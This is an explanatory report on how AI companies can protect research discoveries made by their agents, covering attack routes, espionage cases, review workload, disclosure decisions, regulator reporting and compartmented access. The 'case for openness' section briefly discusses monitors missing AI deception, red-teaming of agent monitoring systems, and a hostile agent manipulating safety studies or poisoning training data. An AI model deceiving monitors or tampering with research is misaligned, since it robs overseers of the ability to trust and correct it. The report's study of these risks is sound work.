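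RAND added these routes mainly because people can communicate an insight to one another. A hidden microphone might pick up a detail about the servers that helps somebody steal weights, but the thief would still have to break in and copy the file. If the microphone picks up two researchers explaining why their new training method works, the thief may already have the discovery.

The number of routes in a category doesn't show how dangerous it is. The nine physical routes include an armed break-in and a military takeover, while the two for bypassing access controls include the simple mistake of leaving a database open. Attackers also tend to combine routes. RAND doesn't regard the list as complete, so a company with defences against all 44 could still be vulnerable.

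### How the experts rated the dangers

The ratings come from the same twenty experts who helped RAND calibrate its security levels. Ten attended the two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and ten took part separately. Before the workshop, participants filled in worksheets on how feasible each attack was and how well different defences would work. Eight experts also gave 45-minute interviews.

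The experts judged whether each route was feasible for each of RAND's five classes of attacker. The researchers combined these yes-or-no answers into scores from 1 to 5. They then compared the attackers' scores with scores for the defences and adjusted the security levels where a defence looked too weak or needlessly strong. Participants and people attending the Frontier Model Forum commented on the draft.

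The experts consistently ranked human intelligence (gathering secrets from people) as the most serious threat. They worried about spies and about employees who reveal too much in conference talks or casual conversations. AI researchers are used to discussing their work openly, and they may not realise that a detail they find routine is one their employer wants to keep secret.

The experts also thought that even an amateur with $1,000 could use several of the routes, including exposed credentials, badly configured systems, tricking employees, leaks from former employees and attacks through shared software. These routes work mostly because the defender has made a mistake, so the attacker needs little skill. Tampering with hardware before it reaches the company is much harder for amateurs.

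These ratings help find neglected weaknesses, but they don't measure how often secrets leak. Twenty people is a small group, and RAND listed only one of them as an AI research expert. That is a serious gap for a study of research secrets, because security specialists can judge whether somebody could record a meeting, but an AI researcher is better placed to judge whether a rival could use what it heard.

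The experts' backgrounds also seem to have affected their answers. Those who had worked in intelligence mostly considered advanced physical protection essential for defending against states, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that it was necessary or worth the cost. RAND listed three participants as specialists in human intelligence attacks, so a different group might have put software attacks first.

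The ratings also predate most automated research. Employees can't gossip about a technique that an agent found and none of them has read about. But the agent has written it down, probably with the test results and the reasons it works, so somebody with access to the files can take it without understanding it. For new discoveries, automation therefore probably makes careless conversation a less important source of leaks and copied files a more important one, even before counting leaks through the agents themselves. The difference shrinks once the company decides to use a discovery, because engineers then have to learn about it.

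### What Linwei Ding took from Google

The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, shows how an insider can take know-how by copying files. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, describes the trial evidence in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information from Google's network to a personal cloud account. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, then began founding one of his own. He told potential investors that he could give them an AI supercomputer by copying and adapting Google's technology. He moved the files to his own computer in December 2023, shortly before he resigned.

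The secrets described how Google's AI supercomputers work, covering its TPU chips, its systems built from graphics processors, a network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. Prosecutors classed 105 of the documents as trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*. The prosecutors' account of the verdict lists no model weights.

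This was therefore a theft of know-how, though not everything taken fits RAND's definition of an algorithmic insight. Software that trains large models more efficiently fits well, while chip design is closer to hardware engineering. The documents also date from before AI systems did much of this work, so the case is evidence about how research secrets leave a company, but not specifically about machine-made discoveries.

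On 29 January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft convictions but threw out the espionage convictions. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that the Chinese government would benefit.

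In September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that he was also fined $2,500, while Business Today (2026) gives the fine as $25,000. Ding is appealing his conviction.

In October, the American government also imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to Ding, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026). The sanctions are a government decision and don't revive the espionage charges. The courts have so far established that Ding stole trade secrets, but not that he spied for China.

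Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. This helped Ding's defence, but it is worrying for anyone trying to protect research, because a disorganised employee still copied thousands of confidential pages from Google over about eleven months.

A cap on outgoing data would hardly have slowed him. If each page held 3 kilobytes of text, 2,000 pages would come to 6 megabytes, which would take about nine minutes to send at the average rate allowed by the 1-gigabyte daily limit. Pictures and diagrams would make the files larger, but uploads spread over months would still fit easily within the limit.

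Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the 2025 indictment of Ding, without naming him, as an example of the risk from former employees. But he did most of the damage while he still worked at Google, so a company relying on exit interviews would have caught the problem far too late.

### Spying that remains unproved

In a more recent case, OpenAI staff found a hidden audio recorder in an executive conference room on 30 September 2026, according to the criminal complaint summarised in *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026). The Justice Department says the room was regularly used to discuss proprietary research, product plans and dealings with governments. Police arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October. The complaint alleges that he had no authority to enter the room and had looked up where executives met.

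Prosecutors also allege that the engineer communicated with a member of the Saudi royal family (ABC News, *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say*, 2026), but they have charged him with only one count of intercepting oral communications and have not accused him of acting for a foreign government. He has pleaded not guilty. In November, a judge granted him $1 million bail, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government (The Jerusalem Post, *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*). Prosecutors have since asked for his return to custody because of his ties to Saudi Arabia (KQED, *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*).

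Investigators found hundreds of audio files on the engineer's computer, but prosecutors say they are still examining what he meant to do with them. His lawyer says prosecutors have acknowledged finding no new evidence of trade secret theft. If prosecutors prove the charge, the case will be an example of surveillance from inside a building, one of the six routes RAND added for insights. A recorder in a meeting room could capture research ideas but not a weight file.

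On 2 December 2026, the New York Times reported on wider spying at AI companies, using court records and over 20 interviews with security experts, company employees and former law enforcement officials. According to IANS's summary of the findings, *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), the threat comes from China, Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors. A member of Google's security team estimated that suspected honey traps, in which a spy uses romance or sex to get information, had nearly doubled in a year.

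An engineer in Google's AI division told the newspaper that a woman had approached him at a gym in New York, claimed to come from a town near where he grew up, and later suggested lunch. He became suspicious and reported her, and Google's security team told him she was most likely a spy. A second person confirmed his account. Nothing suggests that he gave her any secrets.

The claim that such incidents nearly doubled is weak evidence of how fast the threat is growing. It is one person's estimate of suspected cases, and employees recently warned about spies will report more strangers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all gave staff new advice this year, such as avoiding strangers at industry events or not drinking alone in hotel bars.

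American defence contractors are a steadier comparison. The agency that oversees their security identified about 2,900 foreign attempts to obtain sensitive information or technology in its latest annual report, up from just over 2,700. Contractors reported more than 22,000 suspicious contacts, down from about 32,000. Attempts seem to have risen modestly, but contractors are a different target from AI companies and have had decades to learn what to look for.

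According to *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026), the best-known recent allegation involves Jensen Huang, who stepped down as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia after admitting to an affair with a woman whom American officials suspect of spying for China. The article says that China denies it and that Huang told congressional leaders he doesn't believe she was a spy. It also reports that Nvidia's board is investigating but doesn't think company secrets were compromised.

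Anthropic gives a more direct warning in the documents for its stock market listing, quoted in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). The company says that people seeking jobs under false identities have already targeted it, and that states or competitors could pressure employees after they join. Companies have a legal reason to list every risk they can think of in such documents, but Anthropic says the targeting has actually happened. The applicants may not have wanted research secrets, since some people use false identities simply to get a salary.

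None of these accounts reports stolen weights. Only the Ding case includes proven theft, and Ding took know-how. This fits the experts' view that people are the main weakness, but the public record is a biased sample. A state that had copied a weight file would try to keep it secret, and so might the victim. Weights have also leaked through people. In 2023, somebody posted Meta's LLaMA model online after the company had shared it with researchers. Conversations are harder to trace than files because they usually leave no log, so more know-how probably leaks by word of mouth than court cases show.

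### The growth of counterintelligence teams

AI companies have started hiring people to find spies. Ma reports figures that Reuters compiled from Revelio Labs, which tracks workforce data. Anthropic hired nine people for counterintelligence work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November. OpenAI's hires rose from nine in 2025 to 22 in 2026, and Nvidia hired 16 in 2026. Most salaries are between $200,000 and $500,000.

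These numbers show that the companies take the threat more seriously than they did two years ago, but they don't show how large the threat is. Even at the top salary, Anthropic's 33 recruits would cost $16.5 million a year, which a company of its size could justify as a precaution. The companies have also grown quickly and would have needed more security staff anyway.

The type of job is more informative than the number of jobs. According to Constantin, Anthropic has recruited from the American intelligence community for "internal risk" roles that involve watching its own staff. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Employees outside Meta's Superintelligence Lab can't enter its building, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Companies would have little reason to restrict who can see what is on an office whiteboard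 if they cared only about copying from their data centres.

In April 2025, Dean thought American companies were unlikely to tighten office and staff security enough by the end of 2026 to stop a $1 million effort to steal their ideas. They have clearly tightened security since then, but the forecast still looks reasonable, because OpenAI's staff found the recorder in the executive conference room more than a year after the company hired a 24-year FBI veteran to run its corporate security.

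## Sorting the results and deciding what may be released

A company can't restrict every file its agents write to a closed office. Its staff need many of the files to do their jobs, and most would be useless to a rival. The company therefore has to decide which discoveries to guard closely and which it can share or publish, before the valuable ones become outdated.

### Grading a discovery by its properties

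Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe six properties that a company can use to grade an algorithmic insight:

- Size is how much information a thief would have to copy or remember.
- Access is how many people need the insight to do their jobs.
- Location is where the insight exists, such as in code, documents or people's memories.
- Visibility is whether outsiders can detect or infer it, for example by using the company's products.
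- Transferability is how well it works on other models, chips and tasks.
- Shelf life is how long it stays valuable.

Size, access, location and visibility affect how easily an insight leaks. Transferability and shelf life affect how much a rival would gain from it. Here is how three invented examples might score:

| Property | One-line training trick | Large data pipeline | Record of failed experiments |
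|---|---|---|---|
| Size | About 100 bytes | 50,000 lines of code, or 2 MB | Many gigabytes, but a summary fits on a page |
| Access | Everyone who works on training | A data team of about 30 | Research agents and a few planners |
| Location | Code, chat messages, memories | One code repository and the machines that run it | Logs on the research computers |
| Visibility | None | Slight, through what the model knows | None |
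| Transferability | High | Medium, since a rival must adapt it | High for common model designs, low for custom chips |
| Shelf life | Months | A year or more | A year or more for the large experiments |

The training trick might be a rule for adjusting one group of weights more slowly near the end of training, which an engineer can explain in a sentence. If it cuts the compute needed by 5 per cent, it saves $50 million on a billion-dollar training run. But a thief who finds the line of code that implements it among thousands of others may not realise it matters. The test results that show the saving therefore need more protection than the line itself, and far fewer people have to see them.

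Nobody can memorise the data pipeline, so a careless conversation is less likely to give it away. A thief could still copy the files in minutes, so the company should concentrate on watching the repository.

The record of failed experiments is the easiest of these to grade too low, because failures seem worthless. Its size offers some protection, but an agent could condense it into a page listing the promising ideas that stop working in large training runs. That page could save a rival months of computing, so it should have a higher grade than the full logs.

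One insight often exists in several forms, each open to a different kind of theft, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't match particular defences to particular types of insight. A company that grades only the official copy of a training recipe will underestimate the risk if somebody has also pasted it into a chat.

None of the six properties measures how much an insight improves a model or how much harm it could do. RAND leaves companies to decide which insights to share, weighing factors such as potential harm, competition and the chance that somebody else will find the same thing. It suggests that post-training and inference insights may need particular attention, because small teams can apply them cheaply to models that anyone can download. For example, an amateur might be able to use a new way of prompting a free model to help design a weapon, but couldn't use a trick that saves 5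 per cent of a billion-dollar training run.

A company therefore needs a separate grade for harm. It shouldn't average that grade with the others, because a short shelf life could then cancel out a serious danger.

### Why people cannot review everything

Suppose a company's agents produce 10,000 results a week and 1 per cent of them, or 100, are sensitive. If a person spends 15 minutes on each result, reviewing all 10,000 takes 2,500 hours, a full week's work for more than 60 people.

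The company could instead use a classifier, an AI model that reads each result and predicts whether it is sensitive. Suppose the classifier catches 95 per cent of the sensitive results and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. Each week it produces

- 0.95 × 100 = 95 correct flags
- 0.05 × 9,900 = 495 false alarms
- 95 + 495 = 590 flags in total
- 100 − 95 = 5 misses

Checking 590 flags takes about 148 hours, which four people can manage. But only 16 per cent of the flags are right, even though the classifier is fairly accurate, because harmless results outnumber sensitive ones by 99 to 1.

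| Assumptions | Flags a week | Share that are right | Hours of checking | Sensitive results missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 590 | 16% | 148 | 5 |
| Four times as many results | 2,360 | 16% | 590 | 20 |
| Classifier catches 99% but wrongly flags 20% | 2,079 | 5% | 520 | 1 |
| Only 0.1% of results are sensitive | 509 | 2% | 127 | 0.5 |

The amount of checking grows in proportion to the agents' output, so the company has to keep hiring reviewers or improving the classifier. Five misses a week add up to 260 a year. Reviewers will also make mistakes, especially when five out of six flags are false alarms. If they wrongly clear a tenth of the sensitive results that reach them, weekly misses rise from 5 to about 15.

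The company would also struggle to find out how many sensitive results the classifier misses. Of the 9,410 results the classifier leaves unflagged, five are sensitive, or one in 1,882. A reviewer checking unflagged results at random would need about 470 hours to find one. A quicker method is to plant known secrets among the results and count how many the classifier catches. With 100 planted secrets and a catch rate of 95 per cent, the estimate is accurate to within about four percentage points. But the company can plant only the kinds of secrets it already recognises, and an unusual new technique may not resemble any of them.

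Fifteen minutes is also optimistic for difficult work. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers in 372 groups after giving its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. A specialist who needed two working days to understand each paper would need more than six years to read them all.

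No human understood some of those papers. A reviewer who can't follow a result is unlikely to be able to judge what else it could be used for. Research on AI training is often easier to sort, because the agent has usually measured how much compute a change saves. A company could at least have a person review every result with a large measured saving, though that rule would miss a small result that becomes valuable only in combination with others.

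### Secrecy by default

Restricting results only after review leaves every sensitive result exposed until someone reviews it. If review takes two days and 100 sensitive results arrive each week, about 29 are exposed at any moment. The five that the classifier misses each week stay exposed indefinitely.

Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and the 1954 act that replaced it, information about designing atomic weapons or producing the nuclear material for them is secret from the moment it exists until officials decide to release it. Lawyers call this "born secret", and the rule applies even to a private citizen who works out a bomb design without seeing any government document. Most other US government secrets are classified only after an official decides that disclosure would damage national security.

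A company could adopt a milder version of the nuclear rule by keeping each result within the project that produced it and reviewing it only when somebody asks to share it. Suppose staff ask to share 200 of the 10,000 weekly results. At 15 minutes each, the reviews take 50 hours. If two of the 200 are sensitive and reviewers miss one sensitive result in 20, they release a secret about once every ten weeks, compared with five a week under the classifier. The workload is also easier to control because it depends on how many results people want to share, not how many the agents produce.

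Default secrecy has its own drawbacks. Of the 9,800 results that nobody asks to share, about 9,700 are harmless, and some would have helped another team. Without knowing those results exist, that team's agents may use computing time to find them again. People also stop taking a "secret" label seriously when it appears on everything. The rule also hides failed safety tests along with training methods, which the company may find convenient.

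An expiry date on restrictions would reduce these drawbacks. For example, the company could open a result to all staff after six months unless somebody gives a reason to keep it restricted. The 1954 act has a roughly similar rule, which requires officials to keep reviewing which nuclear information they can release. The date should reflect how long similar techniques have kept their value, and restrictions on results graded high for harm shouldn't expire automatically.

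The comparison with nuclear law is limited because the Atomic Energy Act binds everyone in the United States, while a company's rule binds only its own staff and systems. A rival that finds the same training method can publish it. Secrecy is still a sensible default for results about training AI, because a company can release a result later but can't take it back once it's published.

### When harmless results reveal a secret together

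Nuclear secrecy also provides the best-known example of someone assembling a secret from public information. In 1979 the American government sued *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, had no access to classified documents. He had pieced the design together from published material, interviews and visits to weapons plants. A judge blocked the article for about six months. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information.

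The same thing can happen with AI research. Suppose a company publishes a fast program for sorting words among 512 groups, a way of saving memory when only eight groups are active, and a note that a standard correction for uneven groups is no longer needed. Each item looks like routine engineering, but together they suggest that the company's next model has 512 specialised parts and uses eight at a time, and that the company has found a new way to spread work evenly among them.

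A classifier that reads one result at a time can't catch results that reveal a secret only when combined. Among 10,000 results there are about 50 million pairs and 167 billion sets of three, which is too many to check. Instead, before releasing something, the company can give an agent the new item and everything it has already published, then see whether the agent can work out anything on a list of protected discoveries. American rules on classified information also cover such combinations, letting officials classify a collection of unclassified items that together reveal something new.

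This test protects only the secrets on the list, and only against agents about as good as the one that runs it. Rivals can search the same publications next year with better models. A company that publishes a lot should therefore hold back somewhat more than the test suggests, particularly results close to its most valuable techniques.

### The weaknesses in cryptography

Two recent decisions show how companies have chosen between secrecy and release. Both concern research results that AI systems helped to find, though not methods for training AI.

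In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so organisations will have to replace the affected methods.

The companies told the American government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They have tightened security around their most capable models and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

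The companies did give defenders enough information to act. The weaknesses don't affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Any organisation can make the same move without knowing how the attacks work.

Withholding the methods therefore protects everyone who hasn't yet switched, but it's unclear for how long. Skilled attackers can learn from the announcement that such weaknesses exist and that AI models can help find them, which may be the most useful hint they could get. Anthropic and OpenAI point out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. The two companies also found weaknesses independently, which suggests that a third could too, though they haven't said whether they found the same ones.

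In one respect, secrecy suits a flaw in cryptography better than it suits a training method, because defenders can make the flaw useless by replacing the vulnerable system. The companies could reasonably publish the details once most important systems have switched. A leaked training method can't be repaired this way, and its owner can only wait for something better to replace it.

The partial disclosure was confusing. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) called for encryption upgrades to speed up immediately, citing private disclosures from AI companies. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the NSA described "a significant threat" in its notice, while three federal bodies, in a joint notice the same day, found no immediate and widespread threat. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay,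 2026) reports that the mixed messages left even cybersecurity experts struggling to judge the danger. Cryptocurrencies fell sharply that week and shares in cybersecurity companies soared.

The companies also haven't named the affected algorithms. A bank can't tell which of its systems to fix first, and bitcoin owners don't know whether the mathematics behind bitcoin's signatures is safe. Naming the algorithms would help them, but attackers would also learn where to look. With the methods still secret, whether to name the algorithms is a closer decision than whether to publish the attacks.

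In the same week, Anthropic published an unrelated discovery instead of withholding it. On 30 November it announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. Independent cryptographers could examine the work once it was published, and they concluded that the attack wasn't practical. Anthropic seems to have sorted the two discoveries by how much harm they could do now, which is a better rule than treating all code-breaking research alike. But outsiders can't check the discoveries it withheld, so they have to trust the companies and the government about how serious those are.

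### OpenAI's release of mathematical results

OpenAI's problem in September was different because it had no settled way to release so many results at once. It announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that a model it began training on 28 August had already solved more than 100 long-standing open problems. These were in addition to the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems.

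The company approached several mathematicians about forming an advisory board. They instead set up an independent body, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), whose nine members accept no payment. AGMAI asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like and received more than 600 replies.

AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) recommends that AI companies publish significant results as soon as possible. For each result, the company should give the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. It should also say how many problems of similar difficulty the model failed to solve, and cite earlier papers that contain the same ideas, even if the model found them independently. The company should put the papers in a repository that no AI company controls.

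OpenAI followed part of this advice on 6 October. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it published the papers with computer-checked versions of many proofs, estimates of the compute used, and statistics on how many problems the model attempted. It provided ten summaries of the model's reasoning, but AGMAI had wanted one for each result. It also put the papers in its own collection on the code-sharing site GitHub while it explored alternatives hosted by mathematicians.

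OpenAI released the results but withheld the model that produced them and most of its reasoning, though it said it was working towards releasing the model. It doesn't say that it limited the summaries for security, but the choice fits the evidence that rivals can use a model's reasoning to train their own models.

The release probably did little to weaken OpenAI's position against other AI companies, because a proof in pure mathematics rarely helps anyone train a better model. It did show rivals that a model can produce such results and roughly how much compute they take. The average result took compute equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. If each of the 372 groups counts as one solved problem, the model solved about 9 per cent of those it tried.

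Mathematicians bore more of the burden. They gained hundreds of results to build on, but had to work to understand them without access to the model that had found them. AGMAI had opened its recommendations by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use. It also wanted companies to fund the work of understanding the results and to stop treating releases as marketing. OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops, conferences and other programmes.

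The weaknesses discovered in cryptography are mathematical, so a company can't assume that a result is safe to release just because it is pure mathematics. OpenAI wrote in September that new mathematics may have a wide range of applications. Its October announcement doesn't describe any check for uses in code-breaking, although the company may have made one privately. Other people's agents can also search the 722 available papers for results that are dangerous in combination.

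OpenAI tailored its release decisions more closely to each result when it announced three further discoveries on 26 October. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and says outside experts recommended a different release strategy for each field. A Chinese-language report by 杨 (2026), *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, describes how OpenAI handled each result. It published the mathematical proof at once. Three specialists led the effort to check and explain a result about the limits of fast algorithms, including two who had helped propose the assumption it overturned. A group of experts that included a Nobel laureate was reviewing the physics result.

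Outside experts were mainly deciding how to help people understand these results, but the same arrangement could also help with security. A specialist who knows what a discovery makes possible is better able to spot a danger than a general reviewer who has 15 minutes.

### The case for openness

In both examples, a company decides what the rest of the world may know. There are good reasons not to let it choose secrecy too easily, especially for findings about safety.

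Suppose a company's agents discover that a common method of monitoring AI systems misses a certain kind of deception. Rivals that use the method will keep trusting it unless someone tells them. If one of their models then causes serious harm, the damage will extend beyond that rival's customers. The company therefore has a reason to share the discovery, even with competitors.

Some safety findings are unsafe to publish. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) distinguishes methods that shape a model's behaviour from safeguards that catch particular violations. A description of a general training method usually reveals no specific vulnerability, but exact details of how a monitor works could help somebody evade it. A company could therefore publish the training method and privately warn other developers about a flaw in a monitor.

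Some safety methods also make models more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, RAND's example of a valuable insight, made language models better behaved and much more useful. A company could call such a technique a safety finding to justify publishing it, or a commercial secret to justify withholding it. An outside reviewer would help, because the company has something to gain from either label.

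Secrecy also removes a check on whether the research is correct. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein, a researcher at METR, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents and found several vulnerabilities that the company's own staff had missed. Such checks become more necessary as agents do more of the research, since a flawed or even hostile agent could manipulate safety studies or slip bad data into the next model's training. If only other agents from the same company read the results, these problems may go unnoticed.

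Scientific credit is another reason to publish. Researchers who can't publish find it harder to show their work, and some will prefer an employer that lets them. People outside the company may also waste months on a problem it has secretly solved. OpenAI announced its 100 solved problems about two weeks before it released the papers, so for a short time mathematicians risked working on problems it had already solved. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), written by 32 mathematicians, recommends shared collections of results and credit for people who contribute to large joint projects. Such collections could make it easier to trace which human ideas an AI system has built on.

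A company can establish that it found something first without publishing the finding. On the day of the discovery, it can publish a hash of the file containing the result, which is a short string of characters that acts as the file's fingerprint. The hash doesn't reveal the contents or help people who are still working on the problem, but when the company later releases the file, anyone can confirm that it existed on that date.

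The hardest argument to weigh is that withholding discoveries concentrates power. The Rupture Brief argues that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult. The same could happen in many other fields if AI systems make most new discoveries and their owners keep them secret. Charnock and colleagues add that insiders could misuse powerful internal systems when nobody outside is watching.

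Publishing techniques for training AI is a limited remedy for concentrated power, though. Publishing the largest training methods would mostly spread power among the few companies and governments that have the chips to use them. Techniques that make existing models cheaper or more capable would reach many more people, including those who intend harm. RAND calls it highly contested whether society gains from spreading general improvements, and thinks the answer may change as AI develops.

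There is also a non-commercial case for secrecy. Barnett and Scher want governments to build the means to halt dangerous AI development, partly through controls on specialised chips. Every published technique that lets developers use fewer chips would make such a halt harder to enforce. People who share this worry will want to keep efficiency gains secret, even if they want AI companies to be more open about everything else.

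The case for publishing is good for most mathematics and general safety methods, but weak for working attacks on systems people still use. The most disputed question is whether to publish large gains in training efficiency. A company has a commercial reason to keep these secret whether or not secrecy benefits the public, so it shouldn't be the only one to decide.

### Informing regulators without a wider leak

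A regulator can learn a good deal about a company's discoveries without seeing the techniques. It might need to know how many important discoveries the agents made in the past three months, how much compute those discoveries save in total, how many the company restricted and whether any leaked. For example, a company could report that its agents' discoveries cut training compute by 40 per cent this quarter. The regulator would learn how fast research is moving, and a thief who read the report still wouldn't know how to copy the discoveries.

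Even totals like this can be sensitive. Charnock and colleagues warn that revealing a large shift of computing towards internal research could push rivals to do the same. They recommend that companies publish only high-level summaries and give the details to regulators and trusted outside reviewers through secure channels. They want a new report whenever a company significantly changes how it uses its internal models, or at least every 90 days.

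Part of the legal basis for such reports already exists. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and New York's RAISE Act requires similar confidential summaries. Neither law specifies what companies must report about their discoveries. Among their priorities, Charnock and colleagues ask what share of the changes to a company's main training process a human expert reviews, and how. This item would be especially useful for automated research.

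Reports every 90 days are frequent enough to show how fast research is moving, but too slow for discoveries that could cause immediate harm. For those, a company needs to know in advance whom to call and how to send the details securely. The cryptography case also suggests that companies and officials should agree on the wording of public warnings before the first one is needed.

Sharing results with a regulator creates new opportunities for theft. If each reader has a 0.5 per cent chance of passing secrets to a rival, sending a research record to an office where 50 people can read it adds a 22 per cent chance of a leak. Letting three inspectors read it at the company adds 1.5 per cent. The inspectors also don't need to take a copy, so no one can steal the record from the regulator's computers, which may be less secure than the company's.

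OpenAI is already testing something similar with private reviewers. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first assessors. The arrangements include a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, disclosure of conflicts of interest and a waiting period before publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to examine how well the company's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. The visit doesn't cover training discoveries and depends on OpenAI's consent. A regulator would need a legal right to enter and to choose which records it sees.

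That right matters because, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge, an outsider can't easily verify a company's own report. If the company sends the regulator a hash, or fingerprint, of its full research record every week, an inspector who visits months later can check that nobody has altered the record since. The regulator would hold nothing worth stealing. But inspectors can't tell from a hash whether the record was complete when the company made it, so they would still have to compare the record with other evidence, such as how much computing the agents used that week.

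## Limiting which people and AI agents can see each discovery

Far more people and agents inside a company can read its research record than any regulator would send to inspect it, so much of the protection comes from limiting what each of them sees. The usual method is to divide the secrets into compartments, each of which only listed people or AI agents may see. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues base their security levels for insights on this idea.

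### What each level adds

Each insight security level includes all the measures of the levels below it. The table gives the main additions and what staff would notice.

| Level | Main additions | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Confidentiality agreements that name insights, software that detects intruders, internal test models kept off the public internet | Almost none |
| ISL2 | Access according to job, encrypted devices, sharing only with teams that need a result, security training and exit procedures | Staff ask before reading another team's sensitive work |
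| ISL3 | Formal compartments with codewords and access lists, labels on files, monitoring of transfers and unusual behaviour | No personal devices or USB drives, locked-down phones, clean desks, spot checks |
| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, two people to open the most sensitive files, production networks cut off from the internet | Approval for foreign travel, searches on leaving secure areas, remote work only from approved sites |
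| ISL5 | Isolated and shielded buildings, government-style vetting, separate suppliers for each compartment | No remote work, nobody in two top compartments, possibly living on site |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the first two levels to disrupt work very little and think many AI companies may already meet them. ISL3 is roughly what careful defence contractors do. At ISL4, the company starts to control its employees' lives outside the office. It asks them to disclose exploitable relationships, reviews what they publish, and makes people in powerful roles take holidays so that whoever covers for them may notice misuse. At ISL5, the company can restrict an insight to people with one country's security clearance, which would be a severe loss for AI companies because they employ many foreign researchers.

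RAND doesn't estimate how much these measures would cost or how much research time would be lost. The experts it consulted mostly agreed that the strongest measures were needed against the strongest attackers and would hurt productivity. They disagreed about whether the protection justified the drawbacks for a particular company.

The burden also varies between companies. ISL4 bans coding assistants that run on an outside vendor's cloud. A leading developer can comply by running its own model inside its secure network, but a smaller company that rents another company's model would lose its agents.

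### One question about a training recipe

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues follow one request through every level at a fictional company. One team has developed a recipe, worth hundreds of millions of dollars, that trains models with much less compute than competitors need. Dr. Chen, who works on another team that chooses training data, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of data.

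With no compartments and little security, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen downloads it to her laptop. An attacker can get the recipe by breaking into her laptop or the account of anyone in the channel. At ISL1, the company encrypts and logs its messages, but Chen, or anyone who steals any employee's login, can still open the other team's files and read the full recipe.

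At ISL2, Chen asks her manager, who asks the head of the other team. The team head sends a summary of how efficiency varies with the data but leaves out the recipe, because Chen doesn't need it. An attacker who takes over her account now gets her own team's files and the summary.

At ISL3 the two teams' compartments have the codewords ALPINE and SUMMIT. An ALPINE researcher writes the summary and sends it through a monitored channel, which raises an alert because nothing has passed between these compartments before. An attacker who controls all of SUMMIT's systems still gets only the summary. If the attacker uses Chen's account to ask one compartment after another for material, the pattern of requests triggers another alert.

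At ISL4, two ALPINE staff must approve the transfer, and Chen's copy carries a unique mark. Any document she writes from it has the same restrictions. At ISL5, she doesn't know who works in ALPINE. An administrative office passes on her request, two researchers write the summary, a security officer checks it, and two people carry it across on a storage device. Because no network connects the compartments, an attacker needs a separate operation against each one.

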